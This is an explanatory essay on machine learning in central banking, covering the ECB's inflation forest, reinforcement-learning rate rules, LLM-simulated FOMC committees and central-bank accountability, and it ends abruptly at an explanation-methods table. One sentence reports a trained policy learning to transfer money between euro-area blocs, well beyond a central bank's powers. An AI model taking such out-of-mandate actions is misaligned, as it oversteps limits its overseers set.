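Suppose the record holds only five earlier months, and inflation six months after each was 1.6, 1.8, 2.0, 2.3 and 3.3%. Each tree sorts the months into groups by features of the economy, such as whether wages were growing faster than 3%, and then places today's economy in one of the groups. One tree might put today with the months followed by inflation of 2.0, 2.3 and 3.3%, and give each a weight of one third. Another might put it with the months followed by 1.8 and 2.0%, and give each a weight of one half. The forest averages each month's weights across all the trees.

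| Inflation six months later | Weight in tree A | Weight in tree B | Weight in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8% | 0 | 1/2 | 3/12 |
| 2.0% | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/12 |
| 2.3% | 1/3 | 0 | 2/12 |
| 3.3% | 1/3 | 0 | 2/12 |

An ordinary forest would report the weighted average, about 2.2%. The quantile forest treats the weights as probabilities. If wᵢ is the weight of month i and πᵢ is the inflation that followed it, the probability that inflation will be no higher than y is

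F(y) = the sum of wᵢ over all months with πᵢ ≤ y.

Here the median is 2.0%, and there is one chance in six of 3.3%, which the average alone would hide.

*Density forecasts of inflation*, a 2023 working paper by Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes that the *European Economic Review* published in 2025, describes the real forest, which has 500 trees. They used monthly data starting in December 1991 and chose 60 variables in four groups: expectations of inflation, cost pressures such as wages and commodity prices, economic activity, and financial conditions. They also included two recent values of inflation. Each question in a tree comes from a new random third of the variables, so that the trees differ more. Each final group had to contain at least ten data points. They made separate forecasts for 3, 6, 9 and 12 months ahead.

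With 500 trees, the forest is a black box. It also only reweights past outcomes, so its forecasts cannot exceed the highest inflation in its record, although the smooth curve that Lenza and colleagues fit to the results when scoring them can extend the range somewhat. Both the forest and the linear models had difficulty when euro-area inflation reached unprecedented levels in 2022.

### Reading a risk from the forecast

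ECB economists compare their own inflation projection with the forest's range, which runs from the 16th to the 84th percentile. If their projection is near the bottom of the range, the forest's estimated probability of higher inflation is high, and the economists call this an upside risk. In the example above, a staff projection of 1.9% would carry an upside risk because that probability is 75%. For a projection below the whole range, it would be more than 84%. A projection near the top of the range would signal a downside risk.

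Arce and colleagues checked these signals against core inflation, which excludes energy and food, for the four quarters of 2025. In the second and fourth quarters, the forest's range lay mostly or entirely above the staff projections, and inflation came in 0.2 percentage points above the projections both times. The projections were more accurate when they were closer to the middle of the range. The range narrowed as each quarter went on and generally still contained the final figure.

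This record is encouraging but very short, with two warnings in four quarters, and two of the forest's designers were among the economists who reported it. The comparison also somewhat favours the forest, because staff make their projection once a quarter while the ECB updates the forest several times, so some of the later runs could use newer data than the projection had. For the first quarter of 2025, for example, the ECB ran the forest in October, November and late January. A miss of 20 basis points is modest, though it matters to a bank that aims for 2% inflation.

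The forest's results reach policymakers. Philip Lane, the ECB's chief economist, showed them in speeches in October 2024 and March 2025 (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2025, *Quantile Regression Forests in Central Banking*). One of his charts attributed movements in inflation to drivers such as wages. But Arce and colleagues do not name a meeting at which the forest changed the decision, and outsiders would find it hard to measure its influence because council members see its output alongside many other forecasts.

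### Is the forest more accurate?

In their working paper, Lenza and colleagues tested the forest on about twenty years of data, ending in December 2022. For each quarter, they fitted it only to earlier months and then forecast the months ahead. They compared it with an average of 500 linear models, each of which predicts inflation from past inflation and four randomly chosen indicators. They scored the distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which is lower when a forecast's probabilities are concentrated closer to the actual figure. For a forecast of a single number, the score equals the distance between that number and the actual figure.

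The published staff projections were single numbers for most of the period, so the researchers compared them with the forest's median. They used the root mean squared error, which measures the typical size of forecast errors and gives large errors more weight, so lower values are better in every column.

| Inflation | Months ahead | Forest, distribution | Linear models, distribution | Forest, median | Staff projection |
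|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline | 3 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Headline | 6 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Headline | 9 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.48 | 1.42 |
| Headline | 12 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.97 | 1.65 |
| Core | 3 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Core | 6 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| Core | 9 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Core | 12 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The forest was slightly better than the linear models for core inflation and worse for headline inflation, which includes energy and food, at nine months or more. The staff were clearly better than the forest a year ahead. Outside forecasters, whom the ECB surveys every quarter, were also better than the forest a year ahead, but worse for the current year. The staff and the outside forecasters had only the data available at the time, whereas the forest had the advantage of later revisions. But unlike the forest, they could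 allow for news such as the invasion of Ukraine.

The models' relative accuracy varied between periods. The linear models did better during the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 and its aftermath, and the forest did better in the low-inflation years before the pandemic. *Forecasting euro area inflation with machine learning models* (Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes, 2023), a summary for general readers, concludes that the forest should complement the existing models rather than replace them. That seems right, because although a policymaker who ignored the forest would have lost little accuracy on average, a second model that makes different mistakes can show when the first may be wrong.

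Lenza and colleagues also found that the forest's forecasts resembled those of the staff. When the forest departed from the linear models, the staff tended to depart in the same direction, with a correlation of about 0.4 at horizons of three and six months. They suggest that expert judgement captured something the linear models missed, such as the way inflation speeds up once enough people expect it to. But part of the correlation arises because both gaps are measured from the same linear forecast, so an error in that forecast moves both in the same direction.

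### Other uses in central banks

Most other uses of learned models are further from the decision. *Artificial intelligence in central banking* (Araujo, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from several central banks. In one, a random forest finds social media posts about prices, and a second random forest sorts them by whether the writer expects inflation or deflation. The difference between the daily counts of the two types of post serves as a measure of public expectations. Neural networks can also split services inflation into parts due to past price rises, expectations, the state of the economy and international prices. Economists at the Bank of England published a network of this kind for the UK in 2023.

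The Bank's rate-setters have also shown some interest in simulated committees. Kazinnik and Sinclair, who built one from language models, thank the participants in a meeting of the Bank's Monetary Policy Committee for comments, which shows that people at the Bank discussed the simulation but not that they use it. At the Federal Reserve, Wendy Dunn and three colleagues wrote a staff note in December 2024 on using generative AI to understand the FOMC's discussions. Studying past debates this way may help staff, but it does not produce a recommendation for the next meeting.

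Language models are now routine office tools at the ECB. Its vice-president, Boris Vujčić, gave usage figures in a speech at a Paris summit on 4 December 2026 (Stanciuc, *ECB's Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*, 2026). The ECB's secure system for language models has 4,700 active users and had handled more than 1.7 million requests since January, almost twice as many as in all of 2025 (EconoTimes, *ECB's Vujčić says AI could lift euro area productivity growth*, 2026). Vujčić said that staff review and validate everything the AI systems generate, and that tools built for specific tasks had brought the largest gains. The usage figures cover the whole bank, including its supervision of commercial banks, so they are weak evidence about the models' role in monetary policy.

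Some of the ECB's research has the same wider purpose. Cyprus Mail's *AI could strengthen financial stability monitoring* (2026) describes an indicator that uses millions of news reports to estimate how likely and how severe a financial shock might be. Its warnings would matter to rate-setters, but its purpose is to detect threats to the financial system.

Models that only prepare information can still affect a decision. In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, Mustacchi (2026) raises this concern about the ECB, where AI already helps to collect, clean and analyse data. If a forecast leaves out a risk, the bank's Governing Council may never discuss it.

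### Could a formula choose the rate?

Economists had rules for setting interest rates long before they had learned models. The best known comes from John Taylor of Stanford University, who proposed it in 1993:

i = 2 + π + 0.5(π − 2) + 0.5y,

where i is the policy rate, π is inflation and y is the percentage by which output exceeds what the economy can sustain. The first 2 is an estimate of the normal interest rate after inflation, and the other is the inflation target. If inflation is 3% and output is 1% below the sustainable level, the rule gives 2 + 3 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 5%. If inflation then rises to 4%, the rule gives 6.5%. The rate goes up by more than inflation does, so borrowing becomes dearer in real terms and spending slows.

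The Taylor rule is a simple reaction function, a description of how the policy rate responds to economic conditions. Anyone can compute it and see why it gives the answer it does. But Taylor chose its coefficients by hand, and a computer may be able to find better ones.

Reinforcement learning is a way to look for them. A program tries out actions in a simulated economy, receives a score after each one, and gradually shifts towards the actions that lead to higher total scores. In *Empirical Equilibria in Agent-based Economic systems with Learning agents* (2024), for example, a simulated central bank observes the last five quarters of prices and the level of production, and sets the interest rate on household savings. Its score in each period is

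−(π − π*)² + λY²,

where π* is the inflation target and Y is total production. The number λ fixes how much inflation the bank should accept for the sake of extra output. The program cannot learn λ from data, because it expresses what people want from the bank. Somebody has to choose it.

Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer applied reinforcement learning to American data in *Optimal Monetary Policy Using Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They fitted equations for the US economy to quarterly data from 1987 to 2007, in a linear version and a neural-network version, and then trained an interest-rate rule inside this artificial economy. They scored the rule on both inflation and output, and the training allowed for the fact that interest rates cannot fall far below zero. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the best linear rule reduced the loss (a combined measure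 of how far the goals were missed) by more than 35% compared with common Taylor-style rules and with the rates the Federal Reserve had set, and a neural-network rule reduced it by 43%.

Most of the improvement therefore came from a linear rule, whose few coefficients a person can read as easily as those in Taylor's rule. The much less readable neural network added comparatively little. Both figures probably overstate the method's advantage, because the rules could be tuned to the same equations and years used to test them, while the Federal Reserve had to set rates without knowing what those equations would turn out to be.

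Later work has extended the approach without removing this problem. Khundadze and Semmler (2025), described in the same survey, trained a policy to control inflation, output and debt in a euro area divided into a northern and a southern bloc. On average it did at least as well as a conventional method that recalculates the best path each period, and it did better when a shock hit one bloc harder than the other. The policy also learned to transfer money between the blocs, which is well beyond what a central bank may decide. *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, 2025) compared nine learning methods with a Taylor rule in a model economy fitted to US data. One of the simplest methods, which keeps a table of how well each rate change has worked in each situation, scored best. Its scores varied by about half their average, so the ranking is weak evidence,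 but it does not support the idea that a good rule must be complicated.

### Simulated committees

Committees debate before setting policy rates, and Kazinnik and Sinclair argue that a mechanical reaction function leaves this debate out. They therefore tried to imitate the FOMC instead of searching for the best rule. Twelve language-model agents each play a particular member, with a profile drawn from that member's biography, speeches and past views. All receive the same economic data, regional reports and financial news from before the meeting. Each agent first recommends a rate in private. The agents then discuss the economy, state the rates they favour, and vote on a proposal from the simulated chair. For comparison, the researchers run a statistical voting model that starts from the same opinions but has no discussion.

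The first version, Kazinnik and Sinclair's *FOMC In Silico* (2025), simulated the July 2025 meeting, when the actual rate was between 4.25 and 4.50%. The language models produced a rate of 4.42% and the voting model 4.38%. The July 2026 version covers 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026. It missed the actual rate by 8.3 basis points on average and came within 25 basis points in 94% of meetings. In 91% of meetings, it correctly predicted whether the rate would rise, fall or stay the same.

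A simple baseline for these figures is a forecast of "no change" at every meeting. It would have been exactly right at 144 of the 218 meetings and, based on the errors that Kazinnik and Sinclair report, would have missed by about 12.6 basis points on average across all the meetings. Coming within 25 basis points is not demanding, since that is the usual size of a change. The 74 meetings at which the Federal Reserve changed its rate are a better test. At those meetings, the simulation missed by 12.8 basis points and got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 35 basis points and 66% for a simple Taylor rule. This is a real improvement, although the agents also saw market interest rates and financial news, which are often strong clues to what the committee will do.

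Two results are evidence against memorization as the main explanation for the decisions that GPT-4o, the language model, produced. Kazinnik and Sinclair found similar errors before and after the model's training data ended in October 2023 (8.2 and 9.1 basis points), though only about 22 of the meetings came after that date. The largest errors came at famous emergency meetings, even though the model could give their outcomes when asked directly.

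Fédéric Holm-Hadulla, of the ECB's monetary policy department, was more cautious about an earlier version. In his slides, *Discussion of FOMC in Silico* (2026), he noted that accuracy was much lower in an "unconditional" test than in the main test, which recreates the actual situation before each meeting, including the current rate. He also pointed out that a decision involves more than an interest rate. A committee has to choose, for example, what to say about its future plans and whether to buy bonds.

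Kazinnik and Sinclair use the simulation to study how committees behave. In one experiment, a president demanded a particular rate from the chair alone, and the other members outvoted the chair. When the president made the demand in public, the members' preferred rates moved by about a tenth of what he had asked for. In another experiment, set in a period of high inflation and weak growth, they replaced four of the twelve members with historical "hawks", who tend to favour higher rates, and the year-end rate changed by 168 basis points. Discussion made the members agree more but did not improve their forecasts. These results come from simulated people, and a language model may exaggerate how predictably a hawk behaves.

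Other groups report similar success at prediction. *FedSight AI* (Hou, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 93.75% for the FOMC meetings of 2023 and 2024. The committee held sixteen scheduled meetings in those years, so this means fifteen correct predictions and one wrong one.

Even an accurate simulation of a rate-setting committee predicts the committee's decisions without showing whether they are right. A perfect copy of the FOMC would have kept rates near zero throughout 2021 while inflation climbed, as the real one did. The simulated members also give reasons for their votes, but those reasons may not be what produced the votes.

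### Why nobody can easily check the choice

To judge a learned rule for setting rates, a central bank would need to know whether the rule's decisions lead to better results than a committee's, but there are few examples to test this on. The FOMC meets eight times a year (*Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, 2025), and meetings held close together mostly respond to the same events. The ECB has set rates only since 1999. The X-ray networks learned the wrong thing even with more than 100,000 training images.

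If a central bank raises its rate to 3% and inflation falls, nobody can observe what would have happened at 2.5%. Rate changes take many months to affect prices, and in that time oil prices, taxes and foreign demand change too. Economists can estimate the outcome at 2.5% only with another model, whose accuracy is also uncertain.

A model of the economy fitted to past data may stop predicting accurately once policy changes. People base their behaviour partly on what they expect the authorities to do, so relationships in the data may hold only under the past policy. Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, and economists call it the Lucas critique.

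Suppose that inflation each year equals what people expected plus any shock. For decades the central bank has reacted firmly to every rise in inflation, so people always expect 2%. An oil shock adds two points, inflation is 4% for a year, and then it returns to 2%. A model fitted to these years may treat the return as automatic. A rule trained inside that model would learn to leave the interest rate alone after a shock, because raising it reduces output and seems to achieve nothing. But once people notice that the bank no longer reacts, they expect 4% inflation to continue and raise their wages and prices to match. Inflation then stays at 4% without any new shock, even though the model described the old data correctly.

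This objection applies to Hinterlang and Tänzer's rules because their artificial economy keeps the same equations whichever rule the bank follows. Economists can reduce the problem by using models in which people's expectations respond to the policy. The result then depends on whether the theory of expectations is right, which historical data may not show. The objection is weaker when a new rule stays close to past practice, since people then have less reason to change their behaviour, but such a rule can also improve less on that practice.

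The ECB's forest largely avoids these difficulties. It forecasts inflation only a few months ahead, before a new rate has had much effect, and the official figures soon show whether it was right. A central bank could run a learned rule alongside its committee for ten years, much as European weather forecasters run their network alongside the physics-based model. The bank could then compare some eighty pairs of rates to see how often the rule and the committee disagreed, but it couldn't tell from them which had been right.

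## What reasons does a central bank owe for its decisions?

Results alone cannot show whether a rate decision was right, so anyone judging a central bank has to rely largely on its reasons. When Ellie Dobson remarked that the Bank of England could not blame a black box, she assumed that the Bank owes somebody those reasons. It does, and its duties include writing letters, attending hearings and publishing votes. But most of these duties are older than the use of machine-learning models, and they concern the decision more than the analysis behind it.

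### Why unelected rate-setters have to explain themselves

Governments gave central banks control of interest rates largely because they could not trust themselves to keep inflation low. A government that has promised low inflation may still cut rates before an election, because the cut creates jobs quickly and raises inflation only later. People who foresee this ask for higher wages at once, and the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. An independent central bank's promise is more credible, but voters cannot remove the bank's members if they dislike the results.

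Accountability usually requires a standard, information about whether officials have met it, and a sanction if they have not. Independence weakens the sanction, as Best points out in *Rethinking Central Bank Accountability in Uncertain Times*. When she wrote in 2016, the US government could dismiss members of the Federal Reserve Board only for cause, which did not include disagreement over monetary policy, and the Canadian government could not dismiss the head of its central bank. The public therefore depends mostly on the information a central bank publishes.

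Interest rates also affect people unequally. Best contrasts a first-time home buyer with a retired couple living on their savings. If rates fall by one percentage point, a borrower with a variable-rate loan of £200,000 saves £2,000 a year, while a couple with the same sum in the bank lose £2,000 a year in interest. The committee may have good grounds for the cut, but the couple never voted for its members and can reasonably ask what those grounds were.

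The legal limits on a central bank can be loose. The EU treaties require the ECB to maintain price stability but do not define it. The ECB itself chose to aim for inflation "below, but close to, 2%" in 2003 and for 2% in 2021. Mendes (2022), in *Constitutive powers and justification*, calls such powers "constitutive" because the bank helps determine the meaning of the rule that limits it. That makes the bank's own reasoning more important, since a court has little else to judge its conduct by.

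Central banks also have a practical reason to explain themselves. The interest rate on a five-year mortgage depends on what lenders expect the policy rate to be over those five years. If lenders know the bank's reaction function, mortgage rates can start to rise as soon as a high inflation figure comes out, before the committee meets. Adrian (2026), in *Current Issues in Forward Guidance*, describes the goal as a stable public understanding of the reaction function rather than certainty about future rates. The head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland drew a similar distinction in October 2026, according to Central Banking's *Hammack* (2026).

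A bank that followed a learned rule could publish it, and traders could then compute the policy rate for any given data. This would give traders much of the predictability they need even if nobody understood the rule, at least until the bank retrained it. But the retired couple could not learn from the published rule whether the bank had a good reason to cut their income.

### What the Bank of England has to publish

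The nine members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee publish their votes and the minutes of their discussion with each decision. The minutes contain judgments as well as forecasts. According to City AM's *Bank of England to 'tolerate slow return' to inflation target*, members had to judge how quickly to bring inflation down to 2% and how long to accept stagnant growth.

The members also answer to the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, and each sends it an annual report. In the one he submitted in February, *Report to the Treasury Committee* (Bailey, 2026), the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, explained that policy had to balance the risk of persistent price pressures against the risks from slow growth and a weakening labour market. At one hearing, the MPs noted that Bailey had often been a swing voter and asked him why. They also asked what he would need to see to vote for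 another cut, which is in effect a request for his personal reaction function.

The best-known duty is the open letter that the governor of the Bank of England must write to the Chancellor, the UK's finance minister, if inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target. The Bank's *Exchange of letters between the Governor and the Chancellor regarding CPI Inflation* (2026) states that the letter must explain why inflation has moved and what the Bank is doing about it. The governor must write again after three months if inflation is still that far from the target.

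On 30 April 2026, for example, Bailey (2026) wrote that inflation had risen from 3.0% in February to 3.3% in March, 0.3 points higher than the Bank had expected in February. He attributed the surprise mainly to motor fuel prices, which the conflict in the Middle East had pushed up. Petrol had risen from 130 pence a litre to about 157 pence by April. In reply, the Chancellor noted the Bank's new inflation forecast of 3.1% for the second quarter and 3.3% for the third (HM Treasury, *CPI inflation*, 2026).

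The Bank also reviews its forecast errors when no letter is due. The Bank of England's February *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) compared December's inflation of 3.4% with the November forecast, which had been 0.1 percentage points too high. Anyone can collect such comparisons into a track record, whatever method produced the forecasts.

### What the ECB owes, and to whom

The ECB answers mainly to the European Parliament. Article 284(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires it to send Parliament an annual report, which its president presents. The president also appears regularly before Parliament's economic committee. Article 296 requires EU institutions to state the reasons for their legal acts, and Article 263 allows the Court of Justice of the European Union to review those acts. Egidy (2021), in *Proportionality and procedure of monetary policy-making*, adds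 that the ECB decides whether to release most of its documents. The Federal Reserve has less freedom to withhold its own, because American courts enforce a disclosure law against it.

A central bank's statement of reasons can be short. In March 2015 the ECB adopted a new programme of government bond purchases, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Heinrich Weiss and Others v Bundesregierung and Others* (2018) reproduces the ECB's main reasons. The bank said that inflation was drifting towards historical lows, that its own interest rates could go no lower, and that its purchases of private assets had not done enough. Buying government bonds would make borrowing easier and so help bring inflation back towards 2%. In 2020 Germany's highest court found this explanation insufficient.

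### The German judgment of 5 May 2020

The case is the clearest example of a court rejecting a central bank's reasons, though it involved neither a policy rate nor a learned model. By November 2019, the euro area's central banks had bought about 2.1 trillion euros of bonds under the programme. Several groups of people complained to the German Federal Constitutional Court that the ECB had exceeded its mandate. The ECB is responsible for monetary policy, while the member states remain largely responsible for economic policy.

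The German judges first put the question to the Court of Justice, which upheld the programme in December 2018. *The ECB's PSPP programme for the purchase of government bonds* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2018) summarises its reasoning. The Court looked only for a "manifest" error in the ECB's analysis and found none. It held that foreseeable side effects did not turn the purchases into economic policy, because a central bank cannot influence inflation without affecting the rest of the economy. The Court also thought the ECB had clearly weighed the interests involved, such as the risk of losses for national central banks.

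The German Federal Constitutional Court voted seven to one not to follow this ruling, according to Freshfields' *The ECB's bond purchase programme in the crosshairs* (2020). In its own summary, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), the court said the ECB had asserted that inflation was too low and that no milder measure would do. But the court found that the ECB had not forecast the effects on savers, tenants, property owners and insurance policyholders, or on weak companies that low rates kept in business, and had not explained why the benefits justified those effects.

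The judges held that no court could tell whether the ECB had stayed within its mandate unless the ECB documented how it had weighed the benefits of the purchases against the harms. They did not rule that the purchases did more harm than good. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, would have to leave the programme after three months unless the ECB adopted a new decision that showed how it had weighed them.

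Three days later, the press department of the Court of Justice of the European Union reiterated in its *Statement Following The Judgment Of The German Constitutional Court* (2020) that only the Court could rule an act of an EU institution unlawful. The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, said the bank was accountable to the European Parliament, Agence Europe reported. In practice, both sides found a way around the conflict. The ECB's council discussed the balance of effects in June 2020 and let the Bundesbank share confidential documents with the German government and parliament. The German parliament said in July that it was satisfied, and in 2021 the German court rejected applications to enforce its judgment further.

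Egidy thinks the request for more reasons was unnecessary. The ECB had already published an account of its January 2015 meeting, which compared bond purchases with waiting and reported that some members thought the drawbacks too great. Its president had acknowledged to the European Parliament that the policy affected savers. She finds the German judges' list one-sided, since it included losses for savers but not, for example, the benefits of low rates for the unemployed in Italy or Spain. She argues that the bank cannot treat price stability as one interest among many, because it is the ECB's primary duty.

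Egidy also distinguishes between officials telling the public their reasons in a narrative and showing the records of how they decided. The German court asked only for a narrative, which the ECB could write in 2020 about a decision from 2015. Even if such an account is accurate, readers cannot distinguish it from a justification invented later unless they also see records from the time. The ECB did release seven documents, but only four became public, and members of the German parliament complained about blacked-out passages in a central one.

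The German judges already knew what the ECB expected the purchases to do for inflation. They wanted to know why it considered that effect worth the harm to other people. A more accurate model of inflation would not have satisfied them, because an inflation forecast cannot provide that reason.

### A forecast of 2.0% and inflation of 3.5%

Suppose that the Bank of England cuts its policy rate because a learned model forecasts inflation of 2.0% a year later, and inflation turns out to be 3.5%. Inflation was in fact 3.5% in April 2025, and Bailey (2025) had to explain it in *Letter from the Governor to the Chancellor*. In this example, the governor has to write another letter, and the Treasury Committee calls a hearing, where its members might ask the following questions.

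| Question | What the Bank needs to answer it |
|---|---|
| Which prices pushed inflation up to 3.5%? | Official price statistics |
| Why did the model forecast 2.0%? | The model's inner workings, or a faithful explanation of its output |
| Will it make the same mistake again? | The model's inner workings, or extensive tests |
| How often had it missed by this much? | Its track record |
| Had it been too confident? | Its track record |
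| Did other forecasts point to higher inflation? | A record of the forecasts available at the time |
| Who relied on the model, and did anyone object? | A record of its use |
| Why did you cut the rate, given the forecast? | The members' own arguments |

The governor could write much of the letter without understanding the model. One part of Bailey's December letter (2025) is headed "Why has inflation moved away from the 2% target?" That question is about prices, not about why the forecast was wrong, and the statistics office publishes how much fuel or food contributed to inflation.

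The model's track record can show whether the Bank should have expected a miss. Suppose the model gave a range of 1.2 to 2.8%, which should contain the result about two times in three. If its errors follow a bell curve, there was about a 3% chance of inflation reaching 3.5% or more. One such miss could be bad luck. But inflation should have exceeded the top of the range in only six or seven of 40 earlier forecasts. If it did so in 15, the Bank should have known that the model was overconfident. Misses from the same few months count for less, though, because they often have a common cause.

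To find out why the model forecast 2.0%, the Bank's economists could run it again with the oil price that actually occurred. If it then forecasts 2.9%, the wrong oil price accounts for 0.9 points of the 1.5-point error, and 0.6 points remain unexplained. The economists need access to the model to do this, but they don't need to understand it. The exercise only measures how the model responds to the oil price, and the economy may respond differently.

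A past record is least helpful for deciding whether to keep using the model. If the model had relied on a pattern that held only while energy was cheap, its record from those years would look excellent. Only inspecting the model or deliberately testing it could reveal the problem before the next miss. MPs have good reason to ask about this, since the Bank can still replace the model even though it is too late to change the decision that went wrong.

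### Accountability for the analysis

In September 2024, Liu, Gullo and Bechara, lawyers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), recommended in *AI and Central Banks* that the bodies overseeing central banks gain a legal mandate to supervise the use of AI. They also recommended that some board members have expertise in AI and that audit committees report directly to the oversight bodies. They thought a central bank may have to disclose why it chose a system, how the system reached its output, and how much that output influenced the decision. The bank would remain responsible even if the fault lay in a vendor's system or in biased data.

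How much a model influenced a decision is the hardest of these to disclose, because committee members see many forecasts and may not know which one persuaded them. Central banks could measure part of this influence if staff wrote down their own forecast before seeing the model's. If staff then changed their forecast from 2.6% to 2.1%, the model would have moved it by half a percentage point. This would not show whether the change affected anyone's vote.

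Liu and colleagues also recommended "explainable AI" that everyone affected can easily understand, a standard that is hard to meet with a forest of 500 trees. Bechara and Gullo have since discussed the subject with Federica Giordano, also of the IMF, in Central Banking's podcast *AI accountability in central banks*. It presents a more practical standard, under which the required level of explanation rises with the risk and impact of the use. The three lawyers also said that the law often protects central bankers from liability for what they do in good faith, but that this protection may come under strain if they rely on AI without meaningful oversight.

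Elisa Mustacchi has made the most direct case for extending accountability to the analysis behind a decision. She argued in October 2026 that formal responsibility can stay clear while real responsibility spreads across models, technical teams and policymakers. If AI plays a material role in an analysis, she wrote, the bank should be able to reconstruct what the system produced, who reviewed it, what limitations they identified, whether anyone questioned or overrode the result, and who took responsibility for using it. She does not think the bank has to publish every model.

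Such a record would let the Bank answer the MPs' question about who relied on the forecast, and it would take little effort to keep. It would also consist of documents from the time of the decision, which Egidy's distinction suggests are better evidence than a later narrative. But even a complete record would not make up for a poor review. Outsiders would also have to see the documents while they still mattered. The US Federal Reserve waits about five years before releasing its meeting transcripts and the Tealbook, which contains its staff forecasts. Koroes (2026), in *Ex-Richmond Fed official calls for greater FOMC transparency*, reports that a former official of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond wants both published sooner.

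### Is a human signature enough?

A common answer to such concerns is that a person will approve everything a model produces. In *From the director*, Wozniak (2026) describes talking to a leading figure in architecture, who said that architects both design buildings and are accountable for their safety. AI is contributing more and more to the design, but he expected accountability to keep people in the profession.

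Requiring an economist to approve a black box's forecasts does not make them more reliable if the economist cannot tell which ones are wrong. Suppose that 10 of the model's next 200 forecasts will be badly wrong. Approving all 200 would leave the 10 errors in place, and rejecting some at random would discard about 19 good forecasts for every bad one. An architect's signature is reassuring partly because an engineer can calculate whether a beam will bear its load, but an economist may have no comparable way to check a black box's forecast.

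In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that their presence can make a faulty system look acceptable. He proposed that agencies instead be required to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. Mustacchi considers oversight meaningful only if people can understand, question and reject a system's output.

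Her condition may be slightly too strict, because a person can challenge a forecast without understanding the model. The ECB's economists compare their random forest with their own projection, and a large gap gives them a reason to investigate. A reviewer with an independent forecast, the model's track record, enough time and the authority to set the output aside can provide a useful check. But staff might stop making their own forecasts once the model seems good enough. Central Banking's *Central banks must not outsource critical thinking to AI* reports a related worry from speakers at a panel in June 2026.

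A signature from someone who cannot challenge the model's output has some value, because it settles who must face the Treasury Committee. A governor who expects hard questions there has a reason to insist on tests before relying on the model. But the signature only helps if those tests take place, and it would be unfair to blame the governor for an error that he or she was given no means to detect.

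### People are black boxes too

The strongest argument against demanding more from models is that people cannot see into one another's minds either. Pierre Baldi made a version of this argument in a feature reprinted by Scientific American, when he remarked on scientists' trust in their own brains. Parliament hears a governor's reasons but cannot observe the thinking behind them, and psychologists have found that the reasons people give for their own choices can be wrong.

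In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often infer the causes of their choices from common ideas about why somebody would choose a thing, rather than observing those causes, so their explanations are plausible but not necessarily accurate.

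In a 2005 experiment on "choice blindness", Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but sometimes secretly swapped in the other one. People noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time. Many explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. In 2012, Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg reversed two statements in a questionnaire on moral opinions that people had just filled in, and 69% accepted at least one of the reversals as their own view.

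These were quick judgements, often about things that mattered little to the participants. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces and found that people noticed about 80% of the swaps if an interviewer first helped them recall how they had chosen, compared with a third otherwise. Rate-setters spend weeks on their arguments and write many of them down, so they probably know their reasons better than someone who has glanced at two photographs. But given these experiments, it is unwise to assume that published minutes give the reasons that decided the votes.

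In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. Judges explain their rulings in terms of aims and beliefs, and nobody asks them to describe the activity of their brain cells. Zerilli and colleagues thought that an explanation at the same level should generally be enough for an algorithm.

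Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022) that a higher standard for algorithms is justified in some situations, such as automated transport. There people may need to know how a system's design led to its behaviour, which an account of its supposed aims and beliefs does not provide. For example, saying that Pomerleau's Humvee swerved because it "believed" the road turned would not have helped him prevent the next swerve, because he needed to know about the grass.

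The right standard for a central bank's reasons depends on their purpose. If a committee member says that falling wage growth will lower inflation, an MP can look up the wage figures and an economist can dispute the link, even if the member voted out of habit. If an opaque forecast first suggested a rate cut, the committee can still defend the cut with evidence about wages and spending, and the model's opacity then matters little. Eamon Duede defends opaque models in science in the same way. The opacity matters much more if the forecast is the main argument for the cut, because then the committee can appeal only to the model's record.

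Markets need more than plausible reasons from a central bank. They use its reasons to predict its next decision, and will be misled if something else determines the votes. People's stated reasons can mislead in this way as much as a model's can. But nine committee members may make different mistakes and can argue with one another, while an error in a model they all use affects all nine at once. People's mistakes are also more familiar than a neural network's, so a questioner has a better idea where to look for them.

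In one respect, though, a model is easier to test than a person. An economist can run a model with a thousand different wage figures and see exactly how the forecast of 2.0% changes, but a governor can't forget the first vote and vote again on February's data with lower wage growth.

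## How do explanation methods account for a single forecast?

Most methods for explaining a black box's forecast systematically change the inputs and rerun the model. They produce post hoc explanations, which describe how the output depends on the inputs without simplifying the model. Each method is used to answer a different question.

| Method | Question it answers | Who might ask |
|---|---|---|
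| Shapley values | How much did each input add to this forecast? | An economist briefing rate-setters |
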